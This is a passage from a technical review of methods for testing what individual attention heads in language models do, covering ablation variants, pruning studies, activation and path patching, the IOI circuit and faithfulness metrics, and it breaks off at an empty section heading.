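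Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used contributions from actual runs. They gave models a long text with one relevant sentence and a question whose answer the model can't find by matching words. For example, a head might read "Eiffel Tower" and write towards the name "Yuki". They scored each head by how much it writes towards the answer when reading the relevant sentence, minus how much it does so when reading an equal length of the remaining text.

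On Qwen3-8B, the model's answers had an average overlap of 0.401 with the correct ones. Disabling the 50 top-scoring heads reduced this to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an older attention-based method reduced it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. But when the same scoring formula used attention weights instead of contributions, it did about as well on two of the six models, and on Gemma-3-27B it found heads that did more damage when disabled.

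This test may be circular. If we choose heads because they write towards the answer, removing them will lower the answer's logit by simple arithmetic. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as writing just as strongly towards the answer but from the wrong parts of the text. That did no more harm than disabling random heads. This control is useful but not decisive, because a head that reads the relevant sentence and writes against the answer also gets a negative score, and we would not expect removing such a head to do harm.

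For single heads, their results are less encouraging. They compared their ten top-scoring heads with the ten that ranked highest when they swapped activations between runs. The two lists shared only two heads for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma-3-12B. They say that the high-scoring heads matter as a group and that we shouldn't assume each one is important.

The closest match between a contribution and the effect of removing one head comes from a model that plays Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions, with a separate token for each way of placing a digit in a cell. Some heads attend mainly to one part of the grid. Direct logit attribution suggested that these heads enforce the rules there, for example by lowering the logits for placing a 7 in a column that already contains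 one and raising them if the column doesn't.

If so, removing such a head should make illegal moves in its region more attractive. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three heads, one at a time, with their averages over 1,280 puzzles:

| Region the head attends to | Change in illegal-move logits there | Change in a control region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
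| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The contributions correctly predicted the direction of the effect and where on the grid it would appear, even though later layers could respond to the removal. So removing a head doesn't simply disrupt the model's play everywhere. But the control is another region of the grid, not another head. Several heads sometimes cover the same region, and Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report how removing a head that attends elsewhere affects illegal moves in columns 4–6.

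## Evidence from removing a head

A head's contribution score measures only its direct effect, not how the rest of the model would behave without the head. Researchers test this by ablation, replacing the head's output and measuring the total effect. The common types of ablation use different replacement vectors, and the same head can look vital under one type and irrelevant under another.

### Four replacements

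Let h(x) be the head's output on prompt x, and c the vector that replaces it.

| Type of ablation | Replacement c | What it compares the head's output with |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | no output at all |
| Mean | the average of h over a reference set of prompts | the head's average output |
| Resample | h(x′), for a prompt x′ drawn at random from the set | its output on some other prompt |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that does the least damage | the most harmless fixed output |

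Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the fourth type. They define the constant as

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x with h set to a), M(x) ) ]

where M(x) is the model's prediction on x, L measures how far apart two predictions are, and E averages over the prompts of the task. To find a*, they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the damage stops shrinking.

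Zero ablation takes away more than mean ablation does. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average, μ, and the variation around that average:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Mean-ablating a head that writes the same vector on every prompt therefore changes nothing. The names can also be misleading. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), "random ablation" means replacing a head's output with another head's output, which may be a vector the first head never produces.

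### Damage from the replacement itself

A hypothetical head outputs a single number, s, which is 7 when the answer is the first name in the sentence and 3 when it is the second. Half the prompts are of each kind. Later layers add s − 5 to the logit of the first name. The rest of the model contributes 1 to the logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's), so the total difference is 3 on every prompt.

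Suppose the model also has an MLP that reacts only to values the head never writes. It lowers the logit difference by 1 when s is 5 and by 4 when s is 0. It does nothing in ordinary runs, so training would not have corrected it.

| Ablation | Value of s | Average logit difference | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 7 | 3 | – |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | 6 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Resample | 3 or 7 at random | 1 | 2 |
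| Best constant | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Losing the information in s lowers the logit difference by 2. The rest of the drop under zero and mean ablation comes from the MLP, which plays no part when the model does the task normally. On a single prompt, resampling lowers the logit difference by 4 if it draws the other value and by 0 if it draws the same one, so one draw isn't enough to support a claim about a single prompt.

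Li and Janson call the first kind of damage deletion and the second kind spoofing. Spoofing includes making later components process the prompt as if it were a different one, or putting them in a state that no training text produced. They prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less average damage than a*, since a random replacement can't do less average damage than the best single value it might take. They conclude that any damage beyond that minimum is spoofing.

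The excess was large when each head and each MLP block in GPT-2 small was ablated in turn on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1 percent of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0 percent of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7 percent of the effect of resampling. Resampling had a larger effect than mean ablation, probably because output from another IOI prompt can carry information about other names.

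The type of ablation also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson ranked the components using each type, then compared each ranking with one they got by replacing a component's output with its output on the same sentence but with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation measures how well the model could have done with a fixed output from the head, which is narrower than measuring what the head did on a given prompt. If every prompt in the set had the same answer, the best fixed output might supply that answer and make an important head look useless. That output may also be a vector the head never produces, and Li and Janson acknowledge that it can still give later components misleading information.

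*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push a model's activations outside their usual range, which can be harmless or seriously misleading depending on how the rest of the network responds. In the invented example, an unusual value would be harmless if the MLP didn't respond to it. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation despite this risk, partly because mean ablation often barely distinguished its groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal, which seems right.

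### The pruning studies of 2019

Much of the interest in removing heads came from two studies of machine translation. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took a trained English-to-French model and set its heads to zero one at a time. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. The intact model scored 36.05.

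The encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. Only 8 of them made a statistically significant difference to the score when removed individually, and in half of those cases the score improved. The largest change was about half a point. At the 1 percent significance threshold, we would expect about one of the 96 heads to pass by chance.

They then removed many heads together, in an order set by gradient times activation. They averaged the absolute value of this score so that a head that helps on some sentences and hurts on others would not seem unimportant. Removing 20 percent of the translation model's heads did no noticeable harm. Neither did removing 40 percent of the heads in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Removing more heads than this made performance drop sharply.

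Removing heads in this order worked better than ranking them by the damage caused by removing each one alone. So the effect of removing one head was an imperfect guide to which heads could be safely removed together.

Kadem and Zheng credit Michel and colleagues with showing that 70 to 90 percent of BERT's heads can be removed with minimal loss. Michel and colleagues report much lower figures for removing heads jointly, 40 percent on their main BERT task and 50 to 60 percent on three others. Pruning also does much more damage in some parts of a model than in others. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in the last layer that connects the French output to the English input of a translation model, BLEU fell by 13.56 points.

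Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, multiplied the output of each head in an English-to-Russian translation model by a gate, then resumed training with a penalty for each open gate. Training closed 38 of the 48 encoder gates and lowered translation quality by only 0.15 BLEU. The heads whose gates stayed open longest tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject.

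Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they removed its heads, so their result differs from one where researchers only switch heads off. They froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that the lost functions couldn't move there. But some functions moved to the remaining encoder heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. So 10 heads can be enough after further training, but we don't know that the other 38 were doing nothing before it.

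They also trained models from scratch with the same small sets of heads, and these did worse than the pruned models. For news and other web text, the smallest pruned model scored 28.90, its counterpart trained from scratch scored 28.41, and the full model scored 29.6. The extra heads may therefore have helped the model learn, even if it could later do without them.

There are other reasons why a head that researchers can prune may have been doing something. Michel and colleagues describe most heads as redundant "given the rest of the model". That condition matters because two heads may write the same information. If either is enough, removing one changes nothing, although both were active. An average over a test set can also hide the effect of a head that matters for only one sentence in a thousand. And a head that is useless for translating news may matter for noisy text from the internet.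 Michel and colleagues compared the effects of removing a head on two such datasets and found a correlation above 0.5, which is substantial but leaves room for heads that matter on only one.

Some heads may be idle, though. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyzes a theoretical model that needs roughly one head for each of a known number of hidden features in the task. Pruning the rest does little harm. With standard softmax, these spare heads attend to irrelevant tokens. Pruning alone can't distinguish an idle head from one with a working duplicate.

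### Does a drop show that the head contributed?

Kadem and Zheng argue that if performance falls when a researcher removes a head, the head must have been contributing causally. They call ablation the strongest method available for establishing causal relationships in neural networks, but warn that it can create unnatural activations and that one head may have several functions.

Their argument is sound in a narrow sense. If an experiment changes only the head's output and the logits change, the head's output made a difference compared with the replacement. But the experiment must change only that head, and Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that doesn't meet this condition.

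In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's twelve heads produces 64 numbers, which the software joins into a row of 768. It then multiplies that row by the output matrix to get a second row of 768, which it adds to the stream. The first 64 entries of the first row belong to head 0, but every entry of the second mixes the outputs of all twelve heads. Because the rows are the same length, it is easy to zero entries in the second by mistake, as the code that Huang audited did.

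Suppose head A produces the number 2, head B produces 3, and the output matrix turns them into (A + B, A − B), which is (5, −1). Setting A to zero before the multiplication gives (3, −3). Setting the first entry to zero after the multiplication gives (0, −1), which removes part of B's contribution and keeps part of A's.

Huang ran both versions on every head in GPT-2 small, using a simple copying task. The prompt lists four common words, then repeats the first three, and the model should continue with the fourth. The effects from the faulty version had almost no correlation with those from the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. The same was true in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, where the correlation was 0.001.

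So code can produce a clear drop in performance and attribute it to a head, even though the drop reveals almost nothing about that head. Readers can check for this only if a paper describes where it intervenes. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), for example, reports zeroing the entries before the output matrix, which is the correct place.

### When accuracy hides an effect

Removing a head correctly can appear to have no effect if the measure can't detect the change. GPT-2 small got 0 percent of a set of addition prompts right, such as "Q: 7+5=", and removing a head can't lower a score of zero. It got 99.5 percent of Huang's copying prompts right. When the score is that high, removing a head can greatly reduce the probability of the model's top choice without changing which choice is on top, so the score stays the same.

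Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, measured in nats (natural-log units). The average was −0.83 nats for copying, equivalent to a probability of about 44 percent, and −7.44 nats for addition, or about 0.06 percent. Both can fall further. For copying, a drop of 0.4 nats would lower the probability from 44 percent to about 29 percent, which may still be more than the model gives any other word.

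### Selecting heads and comparing them with controls

Measuring heads on the same prompts used to select them exaggerates the largest effects, because some heads rank near the top partly by luck. Huang divided 200 copying prompts into two halves, picked the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and measured them on the second. All 144 heads ranked nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so luck had little effect on the ranking.

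The five heads were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Huang compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads, then with 1,000 sets that took the same number of heads from the same layers but excluded the original five. The results on the second half of the prompts were:

| Heads | Average fall in log-probability (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
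| Sets matched by layer | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The first range is a 95 percent confidence interval, and the other two cover the middle 90 percent of the control sets. None of the 1,000 sets in either comparison matched the selected five, which gives p = 0.001.

These figures are the average effects of removing one head at a time. Huang never removed all five heads together, so the experiment doesn't measure their joint effect.

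The p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks. Huang chose the five heads because they had the largest effects, and the ranking was stable, so removing them was almost certain to do more damage on new prompts than removing random heads. The comparison establishes that heads differ reliably in how much damage their removal does, but the result would be the same if the top five performed some basic function that every task depends on.

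Huang tested for that by subtracting each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The average difference was 0.139 nats for the five heads, compared with 0.011 for random sets. About 8 percent of the random sets had a difference at least as large as the five heads' (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

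In the first run, removing these heads also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27 nats on average, about two-thirds of the effect on copying. Huang concludes that the heads have a replicable effect on copying, but that there is no stable evidence in GPT-2 small that they affect copying specifically.

Addition is a poor task for this test, however, because GPT-2 small can't do it. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.06 percent, so a small change in log-probability may mostly reflect how likely the model is to output any number, rather than its arithmetic. A fall of 0.1 nats also may not mean the same thing at 0.06 percent as at 44 percent. Huang tried no other control task, and compared specificity only with random heads, without matching them by layer. The failure to show specificity is therefore fairly weak evidence that the heads do general work.

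### General disruption as an explanation

Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and three of those are in the first. Because every later layer receives their output, removing them could damage copying by disrupting the model's processing in general, even if the heads have no specific role in copying.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) studies a much smaller model, with four layers of four heads. Late in training, zeroing any head in the first layer raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats, which the paper attributes to those heads' role in reading the input tokens. Earlier, when the model was midway through learning the task, zeroing a head in the second layer raised the loss by only 0.10 to 0.14 nats, while zeroing one in the first layer raised it by at least 1 nat. The paper warns that zeros may give later layers inputs they never normally receive, so some of the increase in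 loss may come from the zeros themselves rather than the loss of the head's output.

Head 0.0, one of Huang's five, is also the control head whose removal had a large effect on Bhattacharjee and Lee's prompt about lions and cows. Because it matters both for repeating a list of words and for naming what cows eat, it may well do something general, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

Position in the network can't be the whole explanation, because removing other heads from the same layers lowered the log-probability by only 0.051 nats. More likely, a few particular early heads prepare information that many tasks use. DistilGPT2 also provides some evidence against a purely positional explanation, since three of its five selected heads are in the first layer, yet their effect was specific by Huang's measure, with a difference between copying and addition of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

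Huang used only zero ablation, so we don't know how much of the 0.412-nat effect would remain if the heads' outputs were replaced with their mean or with resampled outputs. If these heads mainly add a constant vector that later layers rely on, most of the effect could disappear.

Removal sometimes gives a much cleaner result. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected five heads in Llama-3.1-8B for their effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing all five lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, while general ability fell by only 1.0 with either method. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, with a standard deviation nearly as large.

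Two replacements gave similar results here, so damage from the zeros is an unlikely explanation. Broad disruption is also unlikely, because the loss of general ability was small. Scores on simple arithmetic fell even more than GSM8K scores, by 60.2 and 55.4, so the heads may matter more for handling numbers than for reasoning through a word problem. But the experiment removed five heads at once, so it can't establish that each one mattered.

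### Running a removal experiment and reading its result

An experimenter should first check the code on a single layer. Heads in a layer run in parallel, so a correct zero ablation should subtract exactly the head's own vector from the stream, as measured immediately after the attention step. Huang's tests similarly check that only the chosen head's numbers become zero and that switching the intervention off restores the original output. For experiments that remove heads cumulatively, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* checks that different orders of removal give the same result once every head is gone.

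The experimenter should try at least two replacements for the head's output, such as zero and its mean. If zero and mean ablation give similar results, the effect doesn't depend on removing the constant part of the head's output. If only zero ablation does damage, the experimenter can only claim that the model depends on that constant part or is disrupted by an unusual input. The experimenter should use a continuous measure, such as logit difference or log-probability, and keep the results for individual prompts as well as the average.

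The control heads should match the selected ones in number and layer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed 128 or more heads with unusually concentrated attention from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its control condition removed the same number of other heads from each affected layer. With 512 heads, the selected group made up more than half of some late layers, so the control group had to include some of the selected heads. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, the random sets matched the selected heads in number but not in layer, so a difference between them could come from the layers.

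Showing that a head serves one task in particular requires testing the effect of its removal on a second task, which the model must do well enough that its score could fall. Several such tasks would be better, including some that share surface features with the first. For IOI, a useful control would be a sentence with two names whose continuation doesn't depend on which name is repeated. If removing the head hurts both tasks equally, it may handle names in general.

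If the effect survives these checks, the researcher can claim that the head changed this measure by a certain average amount over these prompts, compared with the replacement used. A result from one prompt supports this kind of claim only for that prompt. The researcher still can't tell from the drop alone whether the head copies a name, marks it as repeated or keeps the residual stream at a size that later layers can handle.

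A null result supports only the claim that replacing the head made no detectable difference while everything else was in place. How much that rules out depends on the experiment's precision. If the confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.06 nats, the head could still have an effect of 0.03 nats. The head's output on those prompts may also have been close to the replacement, or another component may have made up for the loss, as backup heads do. To conclude that the head did nothing, a researcher has to rule out all of these possibilities, which can't be done just by removing that head again.

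## Evidence from swapping a head's output between prompts

Ablation usually replaces a head's output with something that carries little information about the prompt. Activation patching replaces it with the head's output on a second prompt. Researchers choose the second prompt so that they know exactly how it differs from the first. If the swap changes the model's answer, the head's output depends on that difference, and the rest of the model responds to the change in the head's output.

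### One swap, step by step

For the IOI task, let the normal prompt be the usual one about Mary and John, and the altered prompt one in which Mary does the giving, so that the right answer is "John". The experiment needs three runs:

1. Run the normal prompt and store the head's output at every token position.
2. Run the altered prompt without intervening and record the logit difference.
3. Run the altered prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the stored one, and let every later component recompute.

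The two prompts need the same number of tokens, or the stored vectors would end up at the wrong positions. Researchers usually report the result as a fraction of the gap between the two prompts:

recovery = (LD patched − LD altered) / (LD normal − LD altered)

Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.5 on the normal prompt, −3.5 on the altered prompt and −2.1 after the swap. The swap closes 1.4 of the 7-point gap, so the head's recovery is 1.4 / 7, or 0.2. Recoveries for different heads don't have to add up to 1, and any of them can be negative or greater than 1. If the two prompts have nearly the same logit difference, the denominator is close to zero and the recovery can be very large.

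Unlike a vector of zeros, the stored vector is an output the head really produces. But the patched run still mixes two prompts. One head's output fits a sentence where John gives the drink, while the other heads' outputs fit one where Mary does, and ordinary text may never produce that combination.

### Why mediation analysis calls this an indirect effect

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to separate the routes by which a treatment works. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this to language models, with the change to the prompt as the treatment and a head or neuron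 as the mediator.

Judea Pearl gave the definitions in 2001, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) restates them. Let x* be the original prompt, x the changed prompt, Y the output and Z(x) the head's output on x. For a single pair of prompts, they are:

total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)

natural direct effect = Y(x, with the head set to Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, with the head set to Z(x)) − Y(x*)

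According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl's natural direct effect was a new name for what James Robins and Sander Greenland had called the pure direct effect in 1992. Activation patching measures the natural indirect effect, because it keeps the prompt the same and replaces only the head's output with what it would have been on a changed prompt.

Vig and colleagues used "The nurse said that" as one example. The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, which comes to about 93.

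If putting a head's output from the "man" prompt into the "nurse" run doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the head's indirect effect on the same scale would be 1, or about 1 percent of the total effect. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio, and on that scale the total effect would be 4.5 and the head's effect 0.69, or 15 percent of the total. A statement like "this head accounts for 1 percent of the bias" therefore means little without the scale.

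The word "direct" is another source of confusion, because a head's direct effect on the logits is not the direct effect in mediation analysis.

| Quantity | What changes | Routes that count |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect, in mediation analysis | a word in the prompt | only those through the head |
| Direct effect, in mediation analysis | a word in the prompt | only those that avoid the head |
| Total effect of the head | the head's output | all routes from the head to the logits |
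| Direct effect of the head | the head's output | only those that avoid later components |

The quantities in the first and third rows are equal when they use the same contrast and measure. In mediation analysis, this quantity is called an indirect effect because the prompt is the cause being studied and the head lies on the path from the prompt to the output.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers can also swap in the other direction, storing the head's output on the altered prompt and putting it into the normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, although it involves no random noise, and call putting the normal output into the altered run denoising. Noising tests whether the head's normal output is necessary for the answer when everything else is normal. Denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer when everything else comes from the altered prompt.

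A head can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose heads A and B each write a signal on the normal prompt and nothing on the altered one, and the logit difference is 4 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one. Later layers could combine the signals as an AND gate, which produces the 4 only if both signals are present, or as an OR gate, which produces it if at least one is.

| How later layers combine the signals | LD after noising head A | LD after denoising head A | Is A necessary? | Is A sufficient? |
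|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| OR gate | 4 | 4 | no | yes |
| Each signal adds 2 | 2 | 2 | for half the gap | for half the gap |

A researcher who only runs noising experiments would conclude that head A is crucial in the AND gate and irrelevant in the OR gate. One who only runs denoising experiments would conclude the opposite. Neither has made a mistake, but one result isn't enough to tell how the heads work together.

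The labels also depend on which prompt the researcher treats as normal. If either head's signal is enough to make the model output "Mary", the model outputs "John" only when both signals are missing. The same two heads therefore form an OR gate for "Mary" and an AND gate for "John".

By the definitions above, noising and denoising give the same result if and only if the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that this was approximately true of gender bias in their models, which surprised them because the models are nonlinear. It may not hold for other tasks, so it is safest to run both experiments.

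Calling a head "sufficient" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because the whole model still runs in a denoising experiment, including every later layer that reads the head's output. A recovery of 100 percent means that the head's output was the only thing missing from the altered run, not that the head could do the task alone.

### Path patching

Activation patching measures the head's total effect but gives no information about where that effect goes. A head in layer 7 could be writing towards "Mary" itself or changing where a head in layer 9 attends. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for their study of the IOI task, restricts the swap to chosen routes from one head, the sender, to a receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value of a later head. The procedure is:

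1. Run the normal and the altered prompt and store the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the normal prompt again with the sender's output swapped and every other head frozen at its normal output. Record what the receiver would now read.
3. Run the normal prompt once more with the sender untouched, but give the receiver the recorded input. Everything after the receiver recomputes.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the normal run.

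Suppose the sender is head 8.6 and the receiver is the query of head 9.9. If the logit difference falls, head 8.6 affects the answer by changing which tokens head 9.9 attends to. Step 2 freezes all the other heads, so the swap doesn't affect the query through them.

### How Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards through the model. They made the altered prompts by replacing the names in the original sentences with three unrelated names. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts, so their claims about heads are general.

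Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the final residual stream at the last token. Swapping the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, and swapping that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads attend strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more their output raises its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors of many names by each head's OV matrix and converted the results into logits. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They called these three heads name mover heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being overconfident.

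To find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues applied path patching to the name movers' queries, which identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they swapped all four heads' outputs, the name movers shifted some of their attention from "Mary" to the first "John". These heads read from the second "John", and the researchers called them S-inhibition heads because they suppress attention to the subject of the sentence.

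Another round of path patching, this time to the values of the S-inhibition heads, led to earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do on the prompt about Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | at "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
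| Induction heads | 4 | do the same by attending to "went", the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | carry the signal to the last token and steer name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | take over copying when the name movers are missing |

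The evidence for these roles is uneven. Wang and colleagues tested the copying directly, but for the duplicate token heads they relied largely on attention patterns and say they left out further checks for lack of time. They also didn't trace the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads can't be the whole mechanism.

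Their most informative swaps concern what the S-inhibition heads carry. These heads could be transmitting which name to avoid, or the position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from six sets of prompts that kept, randomised or reversed each kind of information, and put them into the normal run. The logit differences were:

| Information about the name | Position kept | Position reversed |
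|---|---|---|
| Kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone lowers the logit difference by 4.54, while reversing the name alone lowers it by 1.78. So the four heads carry both kinds of information, but position matters more. A single contrast could not have shown this. Because the four heads were swapped together, the result doesn't establish that each of them carries both.

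All the path patching was noising, because it put altered outputs into the normal run, and noising misses heads in an OR gate. This is presumably why Wang and colleagues didn't find the backup heads until they had removed the name movers.

### Testing the circuit as a whole

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over prompts with three unrelated names. If F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit, they set three criteria:

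- The circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M).
- It is complete if F(C without K) stays close to F(M without K) for every set K of its heads.
- It is minimal if, for each head, there is some set K such that removing the head as well as K makes a clear difference.

The completeness criterion is needed because models can contain OR gates. Suppose a model M has two identical circuits, and either one is enough to do the task. A researcher who finds only one of them, C, has a perfectly faithful circuit but only half of the explanation. Removing the components of C from both C and M exposes the problem, because C is then empty but M still does the task.

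The IOI circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, 3.10 out of 3.56. It also looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of its heads, or whole classes of them, from both the circuit and the full model, because the two still had similar logit differences. But when they searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the whole effect. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only 1 percent of its original value.

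A circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads was at least as faithful. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. It scored worse on completeness in tests that removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but both circuits scored about equally badly when the targeted search chose which heads to remove. So a high faithfulness score is poor evidence that a circuit contains all the heads that matter.

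The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating both names should confuse it. When the researchers inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as one saying she had a good day, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on normal prompts. When the extra sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence doesn't by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

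### How far the score depends on the method

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the faithfulness test with small changes to the method. They looked at seven earlier studies of model components and found that no two used quite the same procedure.

One change was to remove edges instead of nodes. Removing a node replaces a head's output for every component that receives it, while removing an edge replaces it for only one. Because path patching finds connections, removing every edge outside the circuit tests Wang and colleagues' claim more closely. This gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 percent when the test also kept to the circuit's token positions. A score over 100 percent means that the model favours "Mary" more strongly with the other edges removed than with them in place.

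Other changes moved the score too:

- Outputs from a random prompt with three unrelated names, in place of the average over such prompts, gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ignoring token positions, so that a head in the circuit stays active everywhere, also lowered the score.
- The score rose steadily with the number of prompts that went into the average.
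- It was higher for sentences in which the giver's name comes first than for those in which it comes second.

The score also depends on whether averaging across prompts comes before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 0.5, averaging first gives 85 percent. Dividing first gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on their data as well.

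Scores also vary widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. Miller and colleagues found some prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and they conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. This weakens claims about single cases in particular. Head 9.9 belongs to a circuit with a score of 87 percent, but that is weak evidence about what the head did on the sentence about Mary and John.

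Which score is appropriate depends on the task being explained. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its only active head reads the characters' positions directly from the input. These positions are the same in every text of the same length, so swapping in another text's values preserves them, and the edge that carries them seems unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero destroys the position information, and the edge becomes essential. Both answers are right, because the two ablations define different tasks. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only explain how the model picks the name.

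That seems right, and it applies to individual heads as much as to circuits. But it doesn't account for everything they found. The number of prompts in the average isn't part of anyone's definition of the task, so a score that depends on it is just imprecise.

### Attribution patching and its false negatives

Patching every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs for each pair of prompts, and about 15 times as many if each token position gets its own run. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass. It uses the gradient estimate from the section on contributions, (h − c) · ∇LD, where c is now the head's output on the altered prompt and the gradient comes from the normal run. The estimate assumes that LD responds linearly to the head's output, so heads that matter can get a score near zero. In 2024, János Kramár, Tom Lieberum, Rohin Shah and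 Neel Nanda identified two common causes of these false negatives and proposed a corrected method, AtP*.

One cause is saturated attention, as in the earlier example where the gradient estimated a true effect of 2 as 0.01. For swaps of queries and keys, AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after. In that example, the weight on "Mary" changes by 0.4997 and the head adds 4 per unit of weight, so the estimate becomes 2.0.

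The other cause is cancellation between a head's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head directly adds 5 to the logit difference and subtracts 4 through its influence on later components, for a total effect of 1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −5 instead of −4, the estimated total is 0 and the method misses the head. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When the blocked layer is the one responsible for the −5, the estimate is 5, which keeps the average above 0.

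The absolute values no longer estimate the total effect, so they are useful for choosing which heads to test but not for reporting what a head did. Researchers normally patch the top candidates properly afterwards. This catches heads with misleadingly high scores, but not heads that the first screening missed, because those are never patched.

### Testing necessity and sufficiency together

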